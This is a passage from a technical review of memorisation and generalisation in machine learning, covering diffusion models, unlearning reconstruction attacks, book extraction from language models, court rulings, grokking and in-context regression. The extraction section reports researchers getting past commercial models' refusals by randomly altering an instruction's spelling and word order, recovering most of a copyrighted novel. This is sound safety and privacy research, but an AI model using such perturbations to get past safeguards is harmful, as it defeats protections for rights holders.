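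With one training sample the overlap is exactly 1, since the model can only produce multiples of that sample. When d is very large and there are n samples, it is about

√(2 log n / (n(1 + σ²))),

where log is the natural logarithm and σ² is a small amount of extra variance that the modeller can add in every direction. Without the extra variance, the overlap is about 0.30 for 100 samples and 0.04 for 10,000. The formula has a simple explanation. In a space of very many dimensions, random samples are almost at right angles to each other. A generated sample is a mixture of all the training samples with random weights, so its overlap with any one of them is that sample's weight divided by the length of the whole list of weights. The length is about √n, and the largest of n random weights is only about √(2 log n).

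So the same model, fitted by the same formula, copies its training images when there are very few of them and mixes them beyond recognition when there are more. Even when the overlap is low, we can use the fitted covariance matrix to check whether a given image was in the training set, as long as there are fewer samples than dimensions. That limit is far above the number of samples at which the outputs stop resembling individual training images. The check works because the matrix allows variation only in certain directions (once we subtract any extra variance). Every training image is a combination of those directions, while a new image almost never is.

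A model's outputs can have a low overlap with its training data even when the model has not learned the population. Maillard and Goldt also compare two models fitted to separate datasets and find that, given the same random starting numbers, they produce similar outputs only once n is comparable to d. With 1,000 training images of a million pixels each, a generated image would have an overlap of about 0.12 with its closest training image, yet two such models would still produce almost unrelated images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had earlier trained pairs of neural networks on separate sets of face photographs. When the sets were small, each network returned its own training images, but when they were large, the two networks produced nearly the same new face.

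### Recovering a deleted example

The five-point line keeps too little to reconstruct its labels, but two lines together can reveal one example exactly. The line fitted to all five points has the coefficients (2.2, 0.6). Without (1,2) they are (3.8, 0.2). The first pair minus the second is (−1.6, 0.4). Now multiply this by X′X, which has the rows (5, 15) and (15, 55):

5 × (−1.6) + 15 × 0.4 = −2

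15 × (−1.6) + 55 × 0.4 = −2

The result, (−2, −2), is a multiple of the deleted example's row in the data table, (1, x). Dividing the second number by the first gives x = 1. The multiple, −2, is the deleted label minus the second line's prediction at x = 1. That prediction is 4.0, so the label is 2.

To see why this works, write β₊ for the coefficients with the example and β₋ for those without it. The first set satisfies X′Xβ₊ = X′y. Deleting example i takes its contribution away from both sides, so (X′X − xᵢxᵢ′)β₋ = X′y − xᵢyᵢ. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

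X′X(β₊ − β₋) = xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ′β₋),

which is the deleted input multiplied by a single number.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*. Machine unlearning updates a model after someone asks for their data to be deleted, to match the model that training without that data would have produced. The attacker has the parameters from before and after the deletion but must estimate X′X from public data about similar people. The number of people in the public sample doesn't matter for recovering the input, because any overall scale cancels in the division.

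Errors in the estimate affect the reconstruction. For the five points, the mean of x is 3 and the mean of x² is 11. An attacker who had the correct mean of x but estimated the mean of x² as 11.5 would conclude that x was 0.5 instead of 1. With large public samples the errors are small. Bertran and colleagues tested the attack on census records from three US states, using ridge regression to predict income. They deleted one record at a time, refitted the model and reconstructed the record's features almost perfectly, although the attack ignored the ridge penalty. When they tried to tell from a single fitted model whether a given record was in its training data, they did little better than guessing.

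The attack also extends to classifiers and to images. For models other than least squares, the equation is only approximate, and it uses the same Hessian used to estimate influence. On a classifier with 4,096 fixed random features, the attack recovered small photographs that clearly but imperfectly resembled the deleted ones.

The attack's limits follow from the equation. If the deleted point lies exactly on the second line, the coefficients don't change and there is nothing to recover. If two people's records disappear in the same update, the attacker gets a weighted sum of the two inputs and can't separate them without knowing more. Deleting one typical point from a million changes the coefficients by only about a millionth of its residual, so the attacker depends on digits of the coefficients that are too small to matter for prediction. Rounding off those digits would often spoil the attack,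 but Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that no single record can noticeably change the distribution of results.

So whether an example can be recovered depends on all the information the attacker has, not just one set of parameters. The attack doesn't show that the first line had stored (1,2). Fitting that line combined the point with four others, and the attacker could undo the combination by using the second line together with X′X.

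### Extracting text from language models

With a language model, an attacker usually has no second version to compare and has to rely on prompts. In the standard test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training text, and count a success if it continues with exactly the other 50. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes longer extractions from 2025. Researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model with published parameters, a short prompt from each book and recovered entire books almost word for word.

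Ahmed and colleagues tried to do the same with four commercial models that had safeguards against reproducing such text. They gave each model part of a book's opening, usually the first sentence or two, and told it to continue word for word. If one unbroken stretch of the reply matched at least 60% of the withheld words, they kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so they randomly changed the instruction's spelling, capitals and word order until one version worked. They then scored how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only long, nearly exact matches. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, single runs gave these results.

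| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the numbers to rank the models, because the settings differed between them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so the 4% reflects when the refusals began rather than how much of the book the parameters hold. The results also don't show that such storage is common. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that Llama was known to have memorised heavily, and most experiments recovered 10% or less.

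If a model recites a text as long as a novel, that is good evidence that it has stored the text. Good prediction alone would be very unlikely to reproduce it. Even if the model gave every correct next token a probability of 0.9, which is very high for fiction, its chance of getting 100 tokens in a row right would be about 1 in 38,000, and a novel runs to many thousands of tokens. The prompt contained only the opening, so nearly all the information about the rest had to come from the parameters.

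Exact reproduction is much weaker evidence of memorisation when the extract is short. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026) studied the Pythia language models, whose training data is public. They collected passages where a model given the first 32 tokens produces the next 32 exactly. Some follow an obvious template, such as computer code for a diagram in which successive lines draw arrows from R23 to Y3, from R24 to Y4 and so on. A model can continue that code without having seen it. Another passage is part of a news article with 783 copies in the training data, and its continuation can't be worked out from the first 32 tokens.

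They classed a passage as a guess if it followed such a template or if the continuation overlapped heavily with the prompt, and otherwise as recall. To check whether the two kinds differ inside the model, they trained a classifier to distinguish guesses, recalled passages and non-memorised ones using the model's attention weights, which show how strongly it connects each pair of tokens. The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 89% for its worst category, compared with about 65% for an earlier four-category scheme. The three-way scheme still did better after an adjustment for the number of categories. Guesses mostly involved the lower layers of the network, while recall involved links between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers.

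Dentan and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of extractable passages are guesses. The evidence from attention weights is suggestive but not conclusive, because repetitive text would produce distinctive attention patterns whether or not the model had stored it. A direct test would compare the model with one that had never seen the passage. Morris and colleagues made a similar comparison using deduplicated web text. When the training set was large enough, their models completed training passages hardly more often than passages they had never seen, so the remaining successes were due to generalisation.

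The opposite error is also possible, since a model can hold information about a text that prompts don't bring out. Morris and colleagues used a model's loss on a text to predict whether the text had been in the model's training data. In some cases they reached an F1 score of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5, even though they couldn't extract any passages from the same model.

In November 2025, an English and a German court reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies of works it was trained on. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court reasoned that Stable Diffusion doesn't "store or reproduce" Getty's works (Castanet, *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images over copyright*). But Getty hadn't argued that the model contains copies, and relied instead on a reading of the statute under which no copy was needed (Slaughter and May, *High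 Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of gen AI*). In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court had to decide whether the models contained the lyrics of nine German songs. It inferred that they did because simple requests for the lyrics produced long, nearly identical texts, which it thought too complex to be a coincidence (Mondaq, *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*). It didn't require GEMA to show where in the parameters the lyrics were, and it compared the model to an MP3 file, which also keeps a recording only approximately (Conventus Law, *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court GEMA v OpenAI*). Getty has permission to appeal, and OpenAI has appealed, arguing that its models learn statistical relationships and keep no copies that anyone could simply retrieve (Deutschlandfunk, *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten*,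 2026).

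## Training experiments with random labels and delayed generalisation

While people who test a finished model usually have to accept the training data its developers used, researchers who train their own can choose the labels. If they assign labels at random, the model can fit them only by memorising. They can also track when during training the model begins to predict new examples well. Linear regression can reproduce many of the striking results that both kinds of experiment have produced in neural networks.

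### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. A network with about 1.65 million parameters fitted all the random labels. On new images it was right 9.8% of the time, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels, the same network also fitted every training image, but classified 86% of new images correctly. A larger network reached 95% training accuracy on a million photographs with random labels from 1,000 classes. Networks could also fit labels attached to images of pure noise. Training with random labels took at most a few times longer.

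Memorising these labels takes little storage. A random choice among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so the labels of the 50,000 training images amount to about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per parameter.

The result mattered because it ruled out a common explanation of why networks predict well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) set out the reasoning in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Classical learning theory guarantees that training error is close to test error if training can produce only a limited range of functions. Networks can represent a huge range, but the guarantee could still apply if gradient descent reached only a small part of it. In that case, the networks should have failed to fit random labels. They succeeded, so the guarantee can't explain their good predictions with true labels.

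Although the networks can fit random labels, they may not be memorising the true ones. The fourth-degree polynomial can fit any labels on the five inputs, but if the labels lie on a straight line, the fitted polynomial is exactly that line, because the coefficients of x², x³ and x⁴ are zero. The same method can therefore produce a short rule or a record of five arbitrary labels, depending on the data. To find out whether a network memorised the true labels, we need evidence beyond its ability to fit random ones.

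Zhang and colleagues also tried randomising only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. A single network was therefore using the remaining pattern while storing the exceptions. Arpit and colleagues (2017) found that networks learn patterns shared by many examples before they fit the exceptions.

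Gradient descent has a similar tendency in linear regression. If the features are uncorrelated, the error in a coefficient shrinks faster when its feature varies more across the training inputs. The model therefore learns the coefficient of a common feature sooner than that of an equally large feature that appears in only a few examples.

### Fitting noise without harm

Bartlett and colleagues (2020) analysed benign overfitting in overparameterised linear regression. Overfitting is benign when a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. Of the many solutions that fit the training labels, they studied the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Gradient descent finds this solution if it starts from zero, because each step only adds multiples of the training inputs to the coefficients.

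We can reproduce the effect with the five points by giving each one 20,000 extra features, each set at random to +0.01 or −0.01. The model now has 20,002 coefficients for five examples. We choose the exact fit to the labels with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, excluding the intercept.

The inner product of a point's extra features with themselves is 20,000 × 0.01² = 2, but with another point's extra features it is typically only about 0.014 in size. The model can therefore use the extra features to correct its output at one training point and hardly change it anywhere else. Correcting a residual r this way adds about r²/2 to the sum of squared coefficients. If the slope is b, the total is b² + Σr²/2, and minimising it is the same as minimising Σr² + 2b². This is the earlier ridge regression, which has a slope of 0.5 and predicts 5.5 at x = 6.

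A new point at x = 6 has its own random extra features, which match none of the five tags, so the model's prediction is usually within a few hundredths of 5.5. Like the fourth-degree polynomial, the model returns the exact labels at the five training points. The polynomial predicts 17 at x = 6 because it has to fit the noise with x², x³ and x⁴, which are large there, while the model with random features fits it with features that have almost no consistent effect on new inputs. This helps explain double descent, in which a model's test error often peaks when it has only just enough parameters to fit the training data, then falls again as researchers add more.

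The model with extra features has memorised its examples. If we removed (1,2) and refitted the model, its prediction at x = 1 would change from 2 to about 4.1. But away from the training points the model is almost exactly a straight line, so the memorised labels hardly affect its other predictions.

This good behaviour depends on the scale of the features. If the extra features were ±0.1 instead of ±0.01, the inner product would be 200, the slope would fall to about 0.03 and the prediction at x = 6 would be about 4.1. The model would still be the minimum-norm solution and fit every label. If the labels depended on just one of the extra features, the model would give that feature almost no weight.

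Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a general objection of this kind to a common explanation of benign overfitting, that training favours simple functions, such as those with small coefficients. How simple a function looks depends on how we describe it, and they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single function to good prediction. The classical theorems concern the range of functions a model can represent. In our example, small coefficients help because x varies much more than the extra features and we assumed that the labels depend mainly on x. The explanation needs that assumption about the data as well as the preference for small coefficients.

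### Learning a rule and its exceptions

In benign overfitting, the memorised labels are noise that nobody needs. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, ask when a model can learn a rule and also recall exceptions that we want it to keep. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and each label is +1 or −1. Most labels follow a fixed linear rule, but a share ε of them, which they call facts, are chosen by coin toss. The training data doesn't mark which labels are facts, so during training they are the same as label noise. They differ only in the scoring, because the researchers measure the model's error on the facts it was trained on as well as its error in applying the rule to new inputs.

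A linear perceptron, which outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the d numbers, can't both learn the rule and memorise the facts well. If it found the rule exactly, it would get half the facts wrong, because their labels are random and match the rule half the time. To fit more facts, it has to move its weights away from the rule. It fits the facts better with a small ridge penalty and the rule better with a moderate one. With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per dimension, no penalty strength gave a reasonably low error on both.

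Kernel regression can do better because it in effect gives each example its own feature, as the extra features did for the five points. When the number of dimensions d is large, two random inputs are almost at right angles, so their inner product divided by d, written ρ, is close to 0. For an input and itself, ρ is about 1. In the kernel pρ + qρ², the first term lets the model learn the linear rule. The second is almost zero for two different inputs but about q for an input and itself, so the model can use it to store one label with little effect on its other predictions.

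Farné and colleagues show that many standard kernels behave like this one, each with its own values of p and q. With squared error, the ridge penalty that gives the best predictions on new inputs is

p(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − q,

or as close to zero as possible if this is negative. The tag strength q is subtracted because it already has the effect of a ridge penalty on the rule. With 10% facts, the best penalty is zero when q is 0.94 times p. A kernel with that ratio recalls every fact and also learns the rule as well as any of these kernels can with squared error. If q is smaller, the best penalty for learning the rule makes the model forget some facts. If q is larger, the model recalls all the facts but learns the rule less well.

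A network with a random, untrained first layer approaches kernel regression as it gets wider, so this also explains why width helps. In very wide networks of this kind with ReLU, q is 0.36 times p, and these networks came close to recalling all the facts while still applying the rule well. With a smoother function in place of ReLU, q is only 0.09 times p, and the networks were much worse at doing both at once. Narrow networks couldn't recall every fact, whatever the penalty.

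In this example, the best of these kernels gets about 20.8% of new inputs wrong, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. The difference matters more with larger datasets because, for a fixed share of facts, the kernel's error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, while the best possible error falls in proportion to 1/n. It is unknown whether any network can reach the faster rate and also remember the facts.

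Farné and colleagues also tested trained networks on photographs. Cats and dogs had their true labels, while 1,228 automobiles, a fifth of the training images, had random ones. After training each network, they refitted its last layer with a range of ridge penalties. With the penalty that worked best on new cats and dogs, a network with random earlier layers failed to reproduce many of the automobile labels. A trained four-layer network still reproduced all of them at its own best penalty.

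The earlier layers of the four-layer network had already been trained on the automobile labels, so refitting the last layer may leave much of the memorisation in place, as it did in Feldman and Zhang's shortcut. But Farné and colleagues found the same tendency when they trained the whole network with weight decay.

### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic problems such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number. It soon answered all its training problems correctly but did no better than chance on the others. After much more training on the same problems, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose rapidly to nearly 100%. They called this generalisation long after memorisation "grokking", a word from science fiction that means understanding something thoroughly.

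Linear regression can also generalise long after it fits its training data, so the learning curves alone don't establish that a network first memorises the answers and later comes to understand the arithmetic. The name "grokking" suggests such a change, and many researchers have looked for one inside the network.

### The same delay in linear regression

In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) use a model simple enough to solve. Each input is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and its label is a weighted sum of them with no noise. The correct weights form a vector T, called the teacher. The student is a linear model whose weights S start at random values. Gradient descent then reduces its average squared error on N training examples. They define accuracy as the fraction of predictions whose squared error is below a small tolerance.

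Let D = S − T be the error in the student's weights. New inputs vary equally in every direction, so the test loss is the squared length of D. The training inputs are a finite sample, so by chance they vary more in some directions than in others. If their variance in a direction is ν, the training loss multiplies the squared error in that direction by ν. The error itself shrinks during training in proportion to e^(−2ηνt), where η is the step size and t is the number of steps. When ν is small, the error shrinks slowly and adds little to the training loss, but its full square still adds to the test loss.

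Two directions are enough to produce a long delay. Suppose the student starts with an error of 1 in both, the variances are 1 and 0.01, and the step size is 0.01. The training loss starts at 1.01 and falls below 0.01 after about 180 steps. The test loss decreases smoothly throughout, but by then it has fallen only from 2 to 0.93, and it does not fall below 0.01 until about step 11,500.

With many dimensions, the delay depends mainly on λ = d/N, the number of weights per training example. When λ is below 1 and both d and N are large, the variances lie between (1 − √λ)² and (1 + √λ)². The smallest is about 0.47 for λ = 0.1 and 0.0026 for λ = 0.9. Late in training, most of the remaining error is in the directions with the smallest variance, so the test loss is about 1/(1 − √λ)² times the training loss. Both fall roughly in proportion to e^(−4η(1−√λ)²t). The test loss therefore reaches any given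 low level later than the training loss by about

log(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

steps. With a step size of 0.01, this is about 41 steps for λ = 0.1 and 56,000 for λ = 0.9.

The formula assumes an extremely small tolerance. Levi and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.001 in their experiments, for which their more exact equations give delays of about 23 and 20,500 steps. With λ = 0.9, training accuracy reaches 95% after about 2,400 steps and test accuracy after about 23,000. Researchers usually plot these curves on a logarithmic time axis, where this delay looks like grokking.

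If λ is above 1, there are fewer examples than weights, so the training inputs don't vary in a fraction 1 − 1/λ of the directions (a third for λ = 1.5). Without weight decay, training never changes the student's weights in those directions, so the same fraction of the initial test loss remains however long training continues.

The student's weights move smoothly towards the teacher's throughout training, and test accuracy rises when most of the errors on new inputs become smaller than the tolerance. If λ is below 1, the teacher is the only linear function that fits all the training labels exactly, so the student can't fit them exactly without learning the rule. Levi and colleagues conclude that a delay of this kind doesn't imply a change from memorisation to understanding. They also report, as preliminary evidence, that their equations predicted the curves of some two-layer networks, including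 a nonlinear one.

### How weight decay controls the delay

The delay in that example needs no weight decay, but in many other cases weight decay is essential. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove that this kind of delay occurs in ridge regression with more coefficients than examples. The model fits the training data early, predicts badly for a long time, and eventually predicts well if there are enough examples.

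The proof splits the coefficients into two parts. One is a combination of the training inputs, and gradient descent soon adjusts it to fit the labels. The other is at right angles to every training input, so it has no effect on the training predictions, just as adding a multiple of (x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4)(x−5) to the fourth-degree polynomial had no effect on its fitted values. Gradient descent on the training error therefore leaves this second part at its random starting value unless there is weight decay.

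Weight decay multiplies the second part by a number slightly below 1 at every step. If the decay is ten times weaker, the second part takes about ten times as many steps to disappear. In one of their experiments, Xu and colleagues used 100 examples, 1,000 coefficients, a step size of 1 and a decay of 0.0001. Their formulas imply that the training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. With a decay of 0.00001, the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 120,000 steps, and the limit for the training error hardly changes.

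The model doesn't have to learn much to pass this test, because the correct outputs are so small that always predicting zero would give a test error of about 0.001, well below the threshold of 0.01. The test error can therefore cross the threshold just because weight decay has removed the random starting coefficients. If all the coefficients had started at zero, there would have been no delay. Xu and colleagues found that the delay depended on the training settings in a similar way in a nonlinear network, but the correct output there was zero for every input. Their results show how a delay can arise and how to control its length, but they are weaker evidence about how a network learns a complicated rule.

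Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also produced grokking in linear regression, but only under unusual conditions. They used two training points and started the model with large weights on three misleading features and a near-zero weight on the useful one. Without weight decay, the delay disappeared. They found delays in Gaussian processes too, with ordinary starting values. In small neural networks trained on arithmetic, the delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of irrelevant random inputs added. They suggest that grokking can happen in any model whose training balances error against complexity, if training finds a complex solution that fits the data before it finds a simpler one.

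### What learning curves can show

The average memorisation score equals the expected gap between training and test performance, so by that measure the linear student has memorised in the middle of training. When the gap closes, the average score is close to zero.

But the student's dependence on individual labels grows throughout training. Its average leverage, the effect of a label on its own fitted value, rises from zero to λ. The memorisation score still ends near zero because the labels have no noise, so the other examples determine each label. The curves show this score falling as the student's predictions improve, but they don't show the rise in leverage.

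A delay can also accompany a real change from one kind of solution to another, even in a linear model. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2025) studies a classifier that adds a constant to a weighted sum of d random numbers and answers with the sign of the result. All the examples have the same label, so the general solution relies on the constant to give the same answer for every input. The memorising solution uses a direction in which all the training inputs happen to lie on the same side of the origin. It fits every training label but gives the wrong answer for new inputs that lie far enough on the other side.

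For large datasets, such a direction almost certainly exists if d/N is above one half and almost certainly doesn't if it is below. The classifier eventually becomes perfect on new inputs whenever d/N is below one half, but never does when it is above. If d/N is just below one half, the training inputs very nearly lie on one side, and training follows the memorising solution for a long time before the constant dominates. Beck and colleagues show that this delay can be arbitrarily long. A late rise in test accuracy can therefore come from a change of solution, as here, or from the steady shrinking of one error, as in the earlier regression, and we have to look at the parameters to find out which.

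Researchers who think the mechanism changes in modular arithmetic have evidence of this kind. Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the inside of a transformer that grokked and, according to Miller and colleagues' summary, divided its training into three phases. The network first memorises the training answers, then gradually builds a general method for the arithmetic, and finally removes the memorised answers. Even on this account, the jump in test accuracy is a poor guide to when the network learned the method, because much of the method forms while test accuracy is still low.

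Others argue that grokking happens because the network's features change. Early in training, a network can behave almost like a linear regression on fixed features, because its tangent kernel hardly changes. Later, training may alter the features. Xu and colleagues report that experiments support this explanation, including in modular addition, but that nobody has yet proved the full sequence of events. Because a linear regression has fixed features, the linear examples can't count against this explanation, but they do show that the delay alone isn't evidence for it. The evidence for a change of mechanism in modular arithmetic therefore comes from what researchers have found inside the networks, including an algorithm for the addition.

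## Transformers trained to do regression from examples in their input

Researchers can train a transformer to fit functions. It receives a few pairs (x, y) from an unfamiliar function, followed by a new x, and predicts the matching y. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network uses the examples in its input without changing its parameters. Given the five points and x = 6, a network that did least squares would predict 5.8. The networks in these experiments are small and, unlike deployed language models, are trained only on regression problems.

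Each training sequence is generated with a new random vector of coefficients, w. The label of each random input x is w′x, sometimes with added noise, and the network has to predict each label from its input and the input-label pairs before it.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a transformer on problems with 20 coefficients and no noise. Least squares finds the coefficients exactly from 20 pairs. The transformer's squared error, divided by 20, was 0.02 after 20 pairs and 0.0006 after 40. Always answering zero would give about 1. They concluded that the transformer couldn't be relying on memorised sequences or coefficient vectors. A rough calculation supports this. To reach an error of 0.0006 by choosing from a stored grid of vectors, a network would need about 47 values between −2 and 2 for each coefficient, or more than 10³³ vectors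 in total.

Akyürek and colleagues reported in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) that transformers followed different regression algorithms depending on their size and the noise in the data. The researchers also recovered some of the algorithms' intermediate results from inside the networks. In the same year, von Oswald and colleagues found that a simplified one-layer transformer learned to take a single step of gradient descent.

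### How one layer takes a gradient step

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma write out the parameters of such a layer in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024). Each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) is one token, and the new input is the token (x, 0). The layer uses linear attention, which weights the values by raw inner products. Its keys and queries keep only the x part of each token, and its values keep only the y part, multiplied by a number η, so its output is

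η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ′x).

The gradient of the loss ½Σ(w′xᵢ − yᵢ)² is Σ(w′xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, which equals −Σyᵢxᵢ when all the coefficients are zero. Starting from zero coefficients, one gradient descent step of size η therefore gives w = ηΣyᵢxᵢ, and the prediction w′x equals the layer's output. For the five points, with a constant 1 appended to each input and η = 0.02, the layer gives 8.32 at x = 6, the same as the first gradient step earlier.

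Mahankali and colleagues prove that no other parameters give this layer a lower average error when the inputs and coefficients come from standard normal distributions. Training fixes η, and the best value depends on the training data. For ten noiseless pairs with a single coefficient, their formula gives η = 1/12. The squares of ten standard normal inputs add up to 10 on average, so the layer's estimate averages 10/12 of the true coefficient. If the inputs are twice as large, the squares add up to about 40 and the estimate is about 3.3 times the true coefficient. Least squares would recover the coefficient exactly in both cases. So a layer can carry out a step of a general algorithm and still give useful answers only for inputs about as large as those it was trained on.

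They also prove that the best layer does the same thing when the labels come from random neural networks instead of linear functions. The layer's structure allows few alternatives, so we can't infer from its use of regression that it has detected a linear pattern.

Claims about what transformers can represent need similar care. Tan and Zhao (2026), in *Ordinary Least Squares is a Special Case of Transformer*, construct a linear layer that gives the exact least-squares answer in one pass, but they build its parameters from the data's covariance matrix. For regression with one input, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a construction that computes the least-squares formula from the examples. It also reports that a network trained to output the least-squares estimate, with a penalty on its parameters, used this construction. *Towards Learning High-Precision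 Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes it as unclear whether such findings carry over to standard transformers, because their attention is different and training may not find an algorithm that the network could represent.

### An experiment that separates memorising from computing

A network has no short list to memorise if every training sequence has new coefficients. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, therefore drew a fixed list of M coefficient vectors and used only those in training, with new inputs and noise in every sequence. Memorising here means storing the M vectors, and the test is whether the network's predictions match those of a method given only these vectors.

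That method is the best possible one for the training sequences. It is a Bayesian estimate that gives each of the M vectors the same probability at the start, then weights each by how well it fits the pairs in the input:

ŵ = Σ pᵢw⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²).

Here w⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th training vector, Sᵢ is its sum of squared errors on the pairs so far, and σ² is the noise variance. The weights pᵢ add up to one.

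A method that has to work for any coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution should instead use ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance:

ŵ = (X′X + σ²I)⁻¹X′y,

where I is the identity matrix. This formula contains no training vectors.

Suppose the only coefficient is the slope of a line through the origin, and the network was trained only on slopes of 0.5 and 2. The noise variance is 0.25, and the network has to predict y at x = 3.

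| Pairs in the input | Slope used in training? | Memorising prediction | Ridge prediction | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | yes | 6.00 | 5.71 | 6 |
| (1, 1), (2, 2) | no | 1.50 | 2.86 | 3 |

In the second row, the slope 0.5 has a sum of squared errors of 1.25 and the slope 2 has one of 5. The weights are proportional to e^(−2.5) and e^(−10), so nearly all the weight goes to 0.5. More pairs from y = x would bring the ridge prediction closer to 3 but leave the memorising prediction at 1.5. The memorising method calculates errors and gives an answer for any x, so it isn't a lookup table, but all its answers depend on slopes stored from individual training problems.

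### Where the behaviour switched

Raventós and colleagues used eight coefficients, up to 16 pairs per sequence and a noise variance of 0.25. For each value of M, they trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences.

With up to about 64 training vectors, the network's error closely matched the memorising method's. The network was as accurate as possible on the training vectors but much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more vectors, its predictions gradually moved towards ridge regression. To find where the switch happened, Raventós and colleagues trained on more sequences with M, the number of training vectors, fixed. When M was at most 2¹⁴ (16,384), extra training moved the network further from ridge regression. When M was 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it moved the network closer, even though each vector had already appeared in thousands of sequences.

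At 2¹⁵ vectors, the network also did as well as ridge regression on vectors halfway between two training vectors, where the memorising method did badly. This is strong evidence against memorisation, since the network would have had a lower training error if it had stored the training vectors and used them properly, as the memorising method does.

The network seems to have had enough space to store the list, although it also needed parameters to use it. It had about 1.6 million parameters by the usual count for its design. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated, it could hold about 43 bits for every coefficient of 16,384 vectors, and even at the lower estimate of 0.78 bits per parameter it could hold about 9. Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network's behaviour could be explained by it storing the vectors only roughly. They blurred the memorising method's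 vectors by the amount that most improved its predictions on new problems, and the network still did better at intermediate values of M.

The threshold depends somewhat on the network's size, and a smaller network with four layers switched between 2¹¹ and 2¹² vectors. Increasing the weight decay also lowered the threshold, but it made the predictions worse. With 8, 16 and 32 coefficients, the threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ vectors, so it grew roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients. The number of vectors needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, so the slower growth of the threshold is further evidence that the network wasn't filling the space with stored cases.

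### Tests outside the training range

Matching ridge regression on the usual test problems doesn't show that a network can do regression on any data. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained a transformer on inputs with 20 numbers that varied in only ten independent directions. It predicted well for new coefficients when the inputs varied in those ten directions, but poorly when they varied in the other ten. Least squares did equally well on both. The transformer's error rose gradually as they mixed unfamiliar directions into the inputs. Restricting the coefficients instead of the inputs gave similar results.

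Least squares was also far more accurate on familiar inputs, with an error several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's once there were more pairs than coefficients. Garg and colleagues' figures are compatible with this, since an error of 0.0006 looks close to zero on a graph but is much larger than a computer's rounding error. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that transformers' errors stopped falling at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude above those of gradient descent. They traced part of the problem to the difficulty of training the networks to multiply precisely. Imprecise multiplication would make any regression algorithm imprecise, so the errors are evidence against exact least squares but not of recall.

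*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes Hill and colleagues' results as consistent with memorisation rather than running an algorithm. But the test coefficients were new even for the familiar inputs, so a memorised list of training vectors can't explain the good predictions. The failures probably occurred because fitting the training data doesn't adjust the first layer's weights in directions in which the inputs never vary, as in linear regression with fewer examples than coefficients. Even a network with a perfect algorithm for the ten familiar directions would probably have failed outside them.

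A similar explanation applies to the experiment with restricted coefficients. Half of the directions never affected the labels in training, so the best predictor for the training sequences ignores them and will be wrong on problems where they matter.

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, tested over 30 small transformers on functions of the form f(x) = ax + b. They argue that a network has learned such a function only if it works out a and b from the pairs, so low error on familiar data isn't enough. They conclude that all their networks failed by this standard. The table gives the squared errors of a 12-layer network trained on coefficients with a standard deviation of 1 and then tested on larger ones. The data had no noise, so least squares would make no errors.

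| Standard deviation of test coefficients | Transformer | Average of the three nearest pairs | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 19.22 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.09 | 52.23 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 4.01 | 199.31 |

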